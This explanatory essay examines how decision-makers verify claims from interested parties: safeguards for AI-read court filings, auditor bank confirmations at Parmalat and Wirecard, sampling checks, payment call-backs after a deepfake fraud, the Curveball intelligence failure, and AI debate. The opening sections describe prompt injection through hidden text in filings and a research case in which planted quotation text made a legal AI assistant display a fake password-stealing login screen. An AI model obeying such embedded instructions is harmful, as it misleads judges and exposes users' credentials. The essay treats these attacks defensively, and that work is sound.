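**One safeguard is to give people and machines the same plain copy.** Staff can print a filing and let the AI read only a scan of the printed pages, so that text invisible on paper never reaches it. Or staff and the AI can both work from the extracted plain text, where staff can see anything that was hidden. According to Sagin, a state court in Rondônia recommended conversion to plain text in 2025. Conversion is not enough if only the AI gets the converted copy, because that copy still contains the hidden instruction. Plain text also removes the headings and bold type that swayed Soumik's judges.

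However, plain text loses charts, photographs and the layout of tables, and scanning introduces errors. Elliott also pointed out to 404 Media that faint text on paper could survive a later scan. The rule does not address misleading words that everyone can see.

**The AI should extract passages, with page references, but not score or recommend.** If the AI gives no verdict, an instruction to agree with the filing can't change one. Extracts are also safer than summaries, which can repeat the author's spin in the AI's own words. But the author's wording can still affect which passages the AI picks, and a set of accurate quotations can be as one-sided as the seller's three passes.

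**A person should check every extract against the filing.** The page references make this quick, and it catches quotations that the AI has invented, altered or taken out of context. The check may come too late if the software can do more than display text. In December 2025, researchers at the security company PromptArmor planted text disguised as a witness quotation in a document and asked Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers, to extract the quotations. According to Mondaq, this made a fake login screen appear that would have sent the user's password to an attacker. The supplier has since fixed the flaw, but a tool for extracting passages should not be able to open web pages.

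**Deciders should not rely on a machine summary alone.** Brazil's National Council of Justice limits AI to a supporting role and requires judges to review its output critically. UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Fighting Fire with Fire* proposes that journal reviewers read the manuscript, an AI assessment and the author's response to it. A busy judge can still comply with such rules by skimming the filing. A stricter version would name the parts the judge must read in full, such as the pages around each extract the ruling relies on.

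Sometimes the decider cannot read the original document. Judge Spader used Google's Gemini to translate the Parauapebas ruling, and a judge who knows no Portuguese could not have checked the translation. Little depended on its accuracy, because he cited the ruling only as an illustration. If a case depended on a foreign document, the court would need a human translator.

### The passage that the AI leaves out

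The most serious gap in these rules is that they don't catch extracts that omit the decisive passage. Suppose a filing has 200 pages, the AI extracts passages from 20 of them, and the sentence that should settle the case is on one of the other 180. A person who checks all the extracts will find them accurate and learn nothing about the missing sentence.

Checking a random sample helps little here, though it can work for a long list of study ratings. A person who reads 20 of the 180 pages has an 11% chance of finding the sentence, and a second model may well miss it too.

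A better approach is to make omissions visible, as a template's compulsory fields do. Before anyone opens the filing, the judge can list the questions that will decide the case and require the AI to return either a passage or "nothing found" for each. A person then searches the filing for any answers the AI didn't find. The AI could still return an irrelevant passage, so the person also has to check that each passage answers its question. The other side can also point to pages that the AI missed.

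None of this covers a decisive point that nobody thought to ask about. Someone has to read the whole filing to find it, and when the stakes are high, the judge should do that reading.

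## Auditors who confirm a balance directly with the bank

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors. Most of the paperwork they see comes from the company they are checking, so they constantly risk being given forgeries that careful reading won't reveal. They therefore rely less on spotting forgeries than on knowing where a document came from and who handled it on the way. For example, they ask the bank directly whether a company has €10 million in its account.

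This works only if the company cannot influence the question or the answer. In two large European frauds, at Parmalat and Wirecard, it could.

### Judging evidence by its source

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under its *AS 1105*, auditors do not have to be experts in authenticating documents. They must follow up if something suggests that a document is not genuine, but otherwise they judge evidence largely by its source. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider generally ranks above evidence from inside the company, evidence the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and originals above copies. More evidence cannot make up for poor quality, so ten bank statements from the company's own files are little better than one.

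*ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the fraud standard of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, lists some signs of a doctored document, such as duplicate serial numbers, unfamiliar fonts, or a last-edited date later than the file's supposed completion date. But auditors don't have to search for these signs, and a careful forger can avoid them all.

The table applies the ranking to a bank balance, with the weakest evidence first.

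| Evidence that the company has €10 million | Who could falsify it without outside help |
|---|---|
| The finance director's word | The company |
| A bank statement that the company forwards | The company |
| A letter from the bank that the company passes on | The company |
| A letter that the bank sends straight to the auditor | Someone at the bank |
| A balance that the auditor reads on the bank's own website | Someone at the bank |

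The third and fourth rows may involve identical letters. An auditor who compared them word by word would learn nothing about which to trust.

Auditors get the fourth kind of evidence through a procedure called confirmation. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which accounts to confirm, sends the request directly to the bank, and receives the reply directly. The auditor can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in, which is more reliable than asking the bank to agree to a figure. If the reply goes to the company by mistake, the auditor must ask the bank to send it again. A spoken answer does not count as a reply. Many banks now answer only through an electronic service, which the auditor may not use if the company could override its security.

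A confirmation is sound if the request reaches the real bank, the bank's answer is true, and nobody changes the answer on its way back. The company's accounts then cannot affect the result, however convincing they are.

### Parmalat and the letter that never reached the bank

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, reported €4.2 billion in cash and similar assets in 2003. Nearly all of it was supposedly in a Bank of America account in New York in the name of Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands, but the account did not exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A* describes a complaint alleging that Bonlat's auditors relied on a forged confirmation that the account held €3.95 billion.

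American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* describes the forgery. Grant Thornton, which audited Bonlat, prepared a request to the bank, and a reply appeared about three months later. The reply was dated 6 March, was on Bank of America stationery, and listed three accounts totaling about $4.7 billion. It bore the signature of a woman who worked at the bank's New York office. She denied signing it, and the bank denied receiving the request.

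Parmalat probably gained control of the exchange when the confirmation request was mailed. American Banker could not establish whether Grant Thornton had sent the letter or let Parmalat send it. According to a January 2004 press article reposted by Viswanath, the auditors seem to have relied on Parmalat's internal mail, which would have allowed Parmalat to keep the request and write the answer. Grant Thornton had chosen the right bank and asked the right question, and the reply looked genuine.

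In December 2003, under pressure from Italy's market regulator, Grant Thornton asked for confirmation again. The bank answered with a three-line fax, according to Storelli in *Corporate Governance Failures*. Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole* reports that the bank denied having any account relationship with Bonlat and called the March letter false. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December, but according to the Taipei Times (2003), Parmalat put the bank's reply about a week later.

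The contrast between the two requests suggests that the route matters, but if the auditors knew about the fraud, the letter may not have deceived them. Italian authorities detained two Grant Thornton partners as suspects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judges Question Parmalat’s Finance Directors, Auditor*. Confirmation protects investors only if the auditor wants to find out whether the balance is real.

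### Wirecard and the second reply

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed that trustees in Asia were holding €1.9 billion for it. In June 2020 it announced that the money probably did not exist (Malay Mail, 2020), and it became insolvent the same month.

Its auditor, EY, had come close to the truth four years earlier. According to the Irish Times (2023), EY asked a trustee called Citadelle about €150 million that Wirecard had reported, and the first reply did not confirm the balance. Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, told EY that this reply covered only "direct cash", not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow. Citadelle sent one to Wirecard later that day.

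Wirecard influenced the confirmation at the reply stage by explaining away an unwelcome answer and passing on the replacement itself. Under the PCAOB's rule on misdirected replies, the auditor would have had to ask Citadelle to resend the second email directly. Even that might not have been enough, because Citadelle was an intermediary working for Wirecard, not the bank that supposedly held the money.

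The client later gained complete control. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, told judges in Munich that he had created Citadelle's bank statements and balance confirmations himself. The Irish Times (2022) reports that von Erffa admitted forging documents that went to auditors, though he denied any part in the wider fraud.

In 2020 two Philippine banks disowned documents that supposedly showed Wirecard's deposits. The chief executive of one of them, BDO Unibank, told Fortune (2020) that Wirecard was "not even a depositor". In another Fortune article (2020), EY defended itself by saying that even very robust audit procedures might not uncover such an elaborate fraud. That defence is hard to accept for the 2016 episode, when the first reply was a warning sign.

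The defence is stronger for the Philippine documents. The Inquirer's *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* reports that the governor of the Philippine central bank, citing a report from BDO, said a BDO marketing officer had fabricated a certificate for EY. An auditor whose request reached that officer could have followed every rule about sending requests and receiving replies and still got a false answer.

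### What auditors must now do about cash

Since 1939, US auditors have had to confirm the money that customers owe a company. The profession introduced that rule after McKesson & Robbins reported fictitious inventories and customer debts that its auditors failed to detect. Cash had no equivalent rule until the PCAOB (2023) adopted the new AS 2310, although many larger audit firms already required or recommended confirming cash balances.

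The new standard applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. The auditor must either obtain a confirmation of cash held by a third party or look directly at the third party's records, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. The auditor should also consider asking the bank about loans and guarantees.

Auditors do not always follow the written rule. They were supposed to keep control of requests and replies under the previous US standard, but PCAOB inspectors still found company staff sending or receiving them. The new standard would not have applied to Wirecard, because Wirecard's securities were not registered in the United States.

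The IAASB (2025) has also revised its international standard on fraud, effective for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The United Kingdom's version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, came out in April 2026 and takes effect on the same date. The international revision emphasizes assessing the risk of fraud and responding to suspicions more than the previous standard did. According to a comparison by Ciferi, it also drops a sentence that let auditors accept records as genuine, although a more general standard still contains that sentence.

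The international fraud standard suggests confirmation as one way to investigate a document that already looks doubtful, so it doesn't help against a perfect forgery, which nobody would notice. AS 2310 does help, because it requires auditors to get outside evidence about cash even when nothing looks wrong.

### How many claims to check

A company may have thousands of invoices, and a long report may contain hundreds of factual claims, so checking everything is often too expensive. If a share *f* of the claims is false, and a reviewer checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false claim is:

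1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Each check has a probability of 1 − *f* of picking a true claim, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that they all do. If 5% of the claims are false, the chance that 59 checks miss them all is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so the reviewer has about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Share of claims that is false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
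|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The number of checks hardly depends on the document's length. A report with 10,000 claims needs at most 59 checks at the 5% level, and a short one needs somewhat fewer, because each check uses up one of the remaining true claims. With 100 claims, five of them false, 45 checks are enough.

A clean result suggests only that false claims are probably rarer than the level the reviewer planned for, not that there are none. The reviewer also needs to decide beforehand what to do if a false claim turns up, such as checking everything or rejecting the document. Otherwise, the author can apologise for the error, correct it, and keep the rest.

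The formula fails if the author knows or chooses the sample. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, ten of them false, and the reviewer always checks the first 59. An author who knows this can put the false claims later in the report, which cuts the chance of catching one from over 95% to zero. A rule such as "check every invoice above €1 million" has the same weakness, because a fraudster can keep false invoices just below the limit. The IAASB therefore requires auditors to make their choice of procedures somewhat unpredictable. The reviewer can announce the number of checks, which may deter false claims, but should draw the sample only after the author submits the final version.

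A random sample will also probably miss a single decisive lie. If exactly one of 1,000 claims is false, a random sample of 59 has a 5.9% chance of including it. Auditors therefore needed to check Bonlat's bank account separately, since it made up more than 90% of the cash that Parmalat reported.

Auditors can make an item's chance of selection proportional to its monetary value. If they had picked one euro at random from Parmalat's reported cash and checked the account said to hold it, they would have had a more than 90% chance of checking the false account. Claims in an ordinary report have no comparable measure of size, so someone has to judge which ones matter most.

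### Asking for the data behind a medical trial

The formula assumes that a check on a false claim always exposes it, but a superficial check may not. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, examined the difference between superficial and thorough checks in a 2021 study of trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. In 2012 he had reported that one researcher's trials had patient groups that proper randomisation was very unlikely to have produced, and the resulting investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*.

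The 2021 study covered 526 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that Carlisle judged 73 of them, or 14%, to contain false data. He considered 43 so badly flawed that he called them "zombie" trials.

Carlisle found false data far more often when he had individual patient data, usually a spreadsheet with a row for each patient, than when he had only the manuscript. He found it in 44% of trials with patient data, as *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* reports, and in about 2% of trials without.

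This comparison exaggerates the benefit of seeing the data, because the journal was more likely to request data when a trial already seemed suspicious. The trials with patient data therefore probably included more false ones to begin with. Carlisle's verdicts were also his own judgments, not the findings of formal investigations. If they were correct, at least 14% of all the submitted trials contained false data, but the true share was probably well below 44%. Seeing the data probably still explains part of the gap, since duplicated rows of patients are visible in a spreadsheet but not in an average.

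*Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a nine-month period from June 2023 in which *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent to reviewers. These requests no longer depended on an editor's suspicion.

Patient data are still weaker evidence than a bank's reply, because the authors supply them. Lying is harder when hundreds of entries have to fit together and match the published results, but a skilled author with suitable software could probably invent a convincing set. Asking the hospital for the records of a random sample of patients would be closer to a bank confirmation.

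### Calling back before making a payment

Companies can use the same principle when someone asks them to send money. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes (realistic AI-generated imitations) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put aside initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, or about US$25.6 million. According to the Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the money went out in 15 transfers before police received a report on 29 January.

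The fraudsters controlled the video call that seemed to provide a check, just as Wirecard controlled the route of Citadelle's second reply. Looking harder at the faces would have helped only if the employee could spot the software's fakes. Business Insider reports that the employee discovered the fraud about a week later by contacting headquarters. Doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

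A call-back rule makes that contact compulsory. Before paying, a member of staff phones the person who supposedly made the request, using a number the company had on file before the request arrived. An incoming call does not count, even if the voice is familiar. A fraudster who imitates that person perfectly still fails unless they can also answer the real person's phone.

The rule needs to cover attempts to get around it:

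- Staff must make the call even when the request seems genuine, because a good imitation removes the suspicion that would otherwise prompt them to check.
- Seniority and urgency cannot be grounds for an exception, since a fraudster can easily claim both.
- Any limit below which staff may skip the call should apply to the total going to new accounts, or a fraudster can split one large payment into many small ones.
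- A request to change the number on file needs a call to the old number first.

A call takes a few minutes, which is reasonable before a payment of millions, but if a company required one for every small invoice, staff would soon start skipping it. The rule also fails against someone who can alter the company's contact records or divert its calls, and against a real executive who is stealing.

### Collusion, cost and claims that nobody outside can confirm

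If the outside source helps with the deception, a confirmation can be worse than none, because it makes the auditor more confident in a false balance. The IAASB acknowledges that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. Collusion also lowers the chance of detection given by the sampling formula. Suppose that 5% of claims are false and that each check exposes a false claim only 60% of the time, because some of the people who answer are involved in the fraud. The chance that 59 checks expose at least one false claim then falls from 95% to 83%, if the failures are independent. If the author arranges for accomplices to vouch for all the false claims, the chance falls to zero.

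Auditors can make collusion harder by writing to a bank's central confirmation department instead of a contact the client suggests. They can also seek a second source. In Wirecard's case, the Philippine central bank found no sign that the money had ever entered the country. But a second source adds little if it relies on the first, which is why intelligence agencies record where their reports come from.

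Confirmation also depends on busy people answering. A form that leaves the balance blank gives better evidence but may get fewer replies, because it takes more effort to complete. Many institutions now tell customers to ignore unexpected requests about their accounts, since these may come from fraudsters. When the PCAOB proposed stricter rules in 2010, some critics objected that auditors would send many more requests without getting better evidence. The objection has some merit when auditors are confirming thousands of small debts, but very little when one account holds most of a company's cash.

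An outside source can also confirm only what the auditor thinks to ask about. A bank can deny that an account exists, but an auditor who has never heard of a lender will not ask it about a hidden loan. After Parmalat's collapse, accountants found net debt of about $17.5 billion, nearly $16 billion of which the company had never disclosed. Confirming every asset on its balance sheet would have exposed the missing cash, but not necessarily the size of these debts.

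No outside source can confirm some claims, such as how many customers will fail to pay next year or whether managers intend to keep a factory open. The IAASB admits that when an accounting estimate turns out wrong, auditors have difficulty telling fraud from honest error. It requires them to compare management's earlier estimates with what later happened. A company that has underestimated its losses five years running deserves less trust in the sixth. But this comparison gives no protection in the first year, or against managers who build a good record before telling one large lie.

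## Intelligence analysis after the false reports on Iraqi weapons

Unlike an auditor, who can write to the bank, an intelligence service often has nobody it can ask to confirm a claim. If an informant says that a hostile government is hiding a weapons programme, the people who could confirm it work for that government. Analysts have to judge the claim by who made it, how it reached them, and whether anyone else independently says the same thing.

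American agencies misjudged an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, whose invented story became part of the public case for invading Iraq in 2003. They later adopted strict rules for recording where claims come from and relied more on formal techniques for weighing evidence. The best known of these techniques has done poorly in tests.

### From Munich to the Security Council

Curveball arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He also claimed to have been present at an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers.

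*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) describes how Curveball's claims reached the CIA. He spoke in English and Arabic, and the BND wrote up his answers in German. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency then translated them back into English and shared them with the CIA. The BND would not let American officers question him and later refused to hand over transcripts. Only one American official met him before the war.

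Prados also reproduces part of the 2005 report of the Silberman-Robb commission, which President George W. Bush set up to find out what had gone wrong. The DIA circulated almost 100 reports from Curveball between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to check who he was. Its officers thought their job was to pass the reports on, and left it to analysts to decide whether he was credible. But analysts reading a translated report could judge only whether the story was plausible, so no American agency had properly checked the man.

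The agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, whereas earlier estimates had said only that it could have them. The new estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources and called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant that what he described was technically possible, but a reader would naturally take it to mean that he was reliable.

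Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. In the passage quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, he said other sources had corroborated the eyewitness, and listed three.

| Source, as Powell described him | Reports on mobile laboratories | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An eyewitness (Curveball) | Almost 100 | He made the story up |
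| A civil engineer | One | He withdrew it in October 2003 |
| A third source "in a position to know" | One | The commission called him problematic too, but the details are classified |
| An Iraqi major who had defected | One | The DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |

### The doubts that did not reach the speaker

Several people had suspected Curveball. The American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. In April 2002 another foreign service, though inclined to believe much of what he reported, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

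That autumn Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, had lunch with a BND representative. Drumheller said the representative warned him that Curveball might be making things up. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later wrote that the representative denied this and remembered saying only that Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify. Even the milder warning would have mattered to a reader who believed there were several good sources.

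CIA staff argued about Curveball's reports on 19 December. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, pointed out that his stories had improved over time and stopped once he had the right to stay in Germany. An analyst from the CIA's weapons centre replied that the reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them. The official who had called the meeting trusted the analyst's expertise and played down the objections in his written summary.

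Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, deny that anyone told them Curveball might be a fabricator. Prados finds their statements hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The commission could not establish exactly who had said what, but it noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder as it moved up the hierarchy and into writing. The commission found no evidence that any of the criticism reached Powell. The Los Angeles Times reported that the BND officer in charge of the case was "aghast" when he watched Powell's speech.

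The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004. By then it had travel records showing he was outside Iraq at times when he claimed to have worked on the laboratories. He could not explain why satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the trailers took. The agencies then withdrew all his reports.

### How five confirmations become one

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a country has a secret weapons plant, and receives five reports that it does. Each source would report a plant 80% of the time if there were one and 20% of the time if there were not, so one report multiplies the odds by four. If the five reports were independent, together they would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, and raise the analyst's estimate from 10% to about 99%.

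The analyst then finds out where each author got the claim.

| Report | Where the claim came from |
|---|---|
| 1. A foreign intelligence service's report | An informant |
| 2. A defence agency's report | Report 1 |
| 3. An allied government's public dossier | Report 1 |
| 4. A newspaper article | An official who had read report 2 |
| 5. A briefing written by a language model | Reports 3 and 4 |

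All five reports lead back to the same informant, so the odds should rise only fourfold and the analyst's belief only to about 31%. Reading the reports more closely would not have revealed the shared source, because each author describes the plant in different words. The agencies' belief that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger lost its main support for a similar reason. The three reports behind it, all from a foreign service, turned out to depend on the same forged documents.

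Tracing reports to their sources would have helped less with Powell's list. It would have shown that almost 100 reports came from one man, but the other three sources were different people. Analysts also had to ask what each source could have known and whether he had a reason to lie.

An agency must also be able to trace a claim forwards, to every document that relied on it. The DIA had issued a notice that the Iraqi major was a fabricator, but it neither withdrew his report nor attached the notice to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise that the report was his. Within months they were using the report again, and it appeared in both the estimate and the speech. The DIA has since begun attaching such notices to the original reports.

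### Rules for sources and uncertainty

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, turned these lessons into two directives, both first issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, directs analysts to cite a source for each judgment that depends on one, and to cite the most original version they can use. They must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its access, motives and possible deception. The directive strongly encourages including a summary in each report of which sources matter most and which meaningfully corroborate each other.

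Such a summary, written honestly for the 2002 estimate, would have revealed that the claim about mobile laboratories rested almost entirely on one man whom the CIA had never questioned. But the summary is still optional. The directive also lets agencies issue urgent reports without full sourcing if they add it within 30 days, by which time somebody may have acted on the reports. And agencies remove the sourcing from public versions, so outsiders listening to a speech like Powell's still could not check whether four cited sources were separate.

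Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), gives words for likelihood fixed meanings, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must treat their confidence in a judgment separately, basing it on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

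Suppose there is a 60% chance that an informant is honest. If he is honest, his report makes it 95% likely that the laboratories exist. If he is lying, analysts should return to their estimate without his report, 20%. The overall likelihood is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65%, which the directive calls "likely". A decision-maker who hears only "likely" cannot tell that discrediting the informant would cut the figure to 20%. Under the directive, the analyst would say that the laboratories probably exist, and in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgment depends on one unverified informant.

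Analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions, consider plausible alternatives, and say what new information would change their minds. Agencies regularly review reports against these standards. These reviews can show whether analysts follow the standards, but finding out whether the standards make judgments more accurate requires a different kind of test.

### Comparing hypotheses, including deception

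The best-known technique for considering alternatives is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. Its main steps are:

1. List all the plausible explanations, making sure that only one can be true.
2. List the evidence.
3. Rate how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that fits all the explanations equally well.
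5. Add up only the negative ratings. The explanation with the fewest points against it is the most likely.
6. Check whether the answer depends on one or two doubtful ratings, and list what future evidence would change it.

This short matrix for Curveball uses real evidence, all of it available by the end of 2002, but the ratings are illustrative.

| Evidence | He saw real laboratories | He is repeating rumours he believes | He is deceiving us |
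|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers copied his design and it worked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buildings he described exist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| He says he was present at the accident | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| A wall blocks the trailers' route | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| He helped less once he could stay in Germany | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−2** | **0** |

Step 4 removes the first two rows. If engineers would succeed in copying the design 90% of the time whether Curveball was honest or lying, an analyst who was 50% sure he was honest should still be 50% sure after learning that they had succeeded (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45)). Yet the CIA's summary of the December meeting listed both facts as reasons to believe him. Removing them would have been the most useful part of the technique here.

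The lower rows are easier to dispute. CIA analysts knew about the wall, but they suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool satellites. If analysts changed the −2 to 0 for that reason, and decided that an honest man might also lose interest in being questioned, the first explanation would score the same as deception. Analysts can still make these changes, but the matrix keeps a record of them.

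The zero for deception is also suspect. A liar can say anything, so almost no evidence is inconsistent with a vague claim that the source is lying. Because the technique counts only inconsistencies, it will tend to favour that claim even when the source is honest. Analysts can correct this by making the claim specific enough for evidence to contradict it. "He invented the work to get asylum" implies that his employer and travel records will conflict with his account. If they had placed him at the site in 1998, that would have counted against this explanation. In fact, his supervisors said he had been fired in 1995, and the records showed him abroad.

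### What happened when analysts tried it

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) and *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) report different results from the same experiment. Fifty British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn and use analysis of competing hypotheses, and let the other half work however they liked.

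The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the Conda were the most likely tribe, with a probability of 46%.

| Result | With the technique | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered which evidence was most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
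| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Neither group did well, since guessing at random would have produced about six right answers in each. The technique made analysts think about which evidence was informative, and Mandel and colleagues found that they judged this better than the other group did. But their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the other group's and less coherent, meaning that they broke basic rules such as adding up to 100%.

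The third row suggests one reason, which is that the technique has no step for considering how common each possibility was to begin with. In this task, an analyst who ignored the tribes' sizes but did everything else perfectly would have put the Acanda first, at 36% to the Conda's 33%, although the Acanda made up only 5% of the population. The scoring rule also discards evidence in favour of an explanation. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, the technique ranks an explanation with almost no evidence for or against it above one that four pieces of evidence strongly support and one strongly contradicts.

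Most analysts did not follow the technique closely. Only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as their training required, and only one applied the rating scale consistently. Their training lasted only half a day, which may be part of the problem, but a procedure that people cannot follow after ordinary training is a weak safeguard.

Simple statistics did much better. Mandel and colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent, for example by taking 10 percentage points off each of four probabilities that added up to 140%. They then averaged the results across analysts. The two steps together cut the average error by 61%.

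Earlier evidence on the analysis of competing hypotheses is limited and mixed. A 2008 study by Lehner and colleagues, with 24 participants, found that the technique reduced bias towards an initial belief among people without analytic experience, but not among those who had it. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave a criminal case to two groups of law students, 191 in total. Neither group showed the expected bias against the suspect, so the technique had no bias to correct, and the students did not apply it properly.

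In a broader criticism, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock argued in 2018 that techniques for countering one bias can overshoot and cause the opposite one, so an analyst trained to be less overconfident may become underconfident. Splitting a problem into dozens of small ratings may also add random error, since each rating is another chance to be inconsistent. The same few researchers produced much of this critical work, and it would be useful for others to repeat it.

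This evidence does not show how well the technique works when sources lie. The analysts in the British experiment read that the captured man had taken a truth serum, so they had no reason to consider deception. A technique that makes people write down "the source is lying" as a possibility might do better where deception is the main danger, but this has not been shown.

Defenders reply that the technique's main purpose is to put reasoning on paper where others can check it. This is a fair point, and the experiment supports it, since the researchers could find the analysts' mistakes by reading their worksheets. A supervisor who saw the row about the wall could have asked why it was given no weight. This justifies keeping the table of evidence and hypotheses, but it doesn't justify trusting the totals. An agency could keep the table, add a starting probability for each hypothesis, and have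 several analysts fill it in separately before averaging their answers.

### Rival teams and devil's advocates

Another remedy is to have someone argue the other side. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, use the agency's secret data to write their own assessments of Soviet forces. The best-known panel, under the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions.

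Its members had been sceptical of the Soviet Union from the start, and several of their conclusions proved too alarming. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the real number. When they found no sign of a new kind of submarine detector, they suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one in secret. CIA analysts reasoned similarly about Iraq when they took years of fruitless searches to mean that the laboratories were well hidden.

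The exercise exposed assumptions that the CIA had left unstated, and the agency had underestimated Soviet missile building in the past. But a rival team chosen for its opinions can replace one bias with another. A team with mixed views would be safer, and both teams should make predictions that somebody later scores.

A less demanding option is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view whatever they believe themselves. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared this with sincere dissent in experiments published in 2001. Groups that heard a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the advocate was known to agree with the assigned position. In a related experiment, an assigned advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. Groups may find it easier to dismiss an objection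 when someone has been told to make it. The experiments used small groups discussing set problems, so the results may not carry over to professional analysts.

Henoch sincerely disagreed in December 2002, so the CIA needed a way to pass her objections on to Powell intact, not an appointed dissenter. ODNI now tells agencies to inform the people they advise of significant disagreements. The safest way to do this is to let dissenters write their own paragraph and forbid anyone else to edit it, since the objections to Curveball grew weaker each time somebody summarised them.

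### What a signed record can establish

Under Directive 206, analysts record sources by hand. For digital files, software can do part of this automatically by attaching a signed content record, such as the Content Credentials that some cameras and AI tools now produce. The software computes a short code from the file's contents, adds details such as the tool and the date, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

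This could make tracing much easier. If every author's software also recorded which documents the author had used, an analyst could see within seconds that the fifth report in the example above was a language model's summary of the third and fourth. American agencies have started to require authors to do something similar by hand. Federal News Network reports that a standard that ODNI issued in December 2024 sets out how to cite material from generative AI.

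Text is harder to label than photographs because anybody can copy the words into a new file and leave behind the record of their origin. A missing record is therefore weak evidence of deceit as long as most honest documents lack one. A valid record can also mislead. If someone pastes in a paragraph that a model wrote elsewhere, the record may correctly identify who signed the file without showing who composed the words. And readers cannot learn from a "written by AI" label whether the text is accurate or what its author left out.

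Even a complete and honest chain of signatures from Munich to Washington would not have exposed Curveball. Every signature would have been valid, because the BND did interview him and the DIA did translate what the BND sent.

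## Debates between AI systems before a less informed judge

Even a complete record of sources doesn't show what a document's author left out. A reader without the time or knowledge to find the omissions can bring in a second advocate, give them the same evidence as the author, and pay them to find what is missing. The reader then judges between two cases instead of having to spot the flaws in one. Courts have long worked this way, and since 2018 AI researchers have been developing a version in which two AI systems argue and a person or a weaker model judges.

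In experiments, people who hear both sides usually judge better than people who hear a single adviser. But they still make many mistakes, and clever wording still sways them.

### How competition can protect a naive reader

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what the parties want may not need competition, because they can treat silence as bad news. A naive one, who takes every statement at face value, can't do this. But competition can still lead them to the decision they would have made with all the information, under two conditions:

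- The evidence is verifiable, so the parties can leave things out but cannot lie. As *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) summarises the model, a party can be vague, but the range of possibilities it names must include the truth.
- For every wrong conclusion, some party has the evidence to correct it and gains by doing so.

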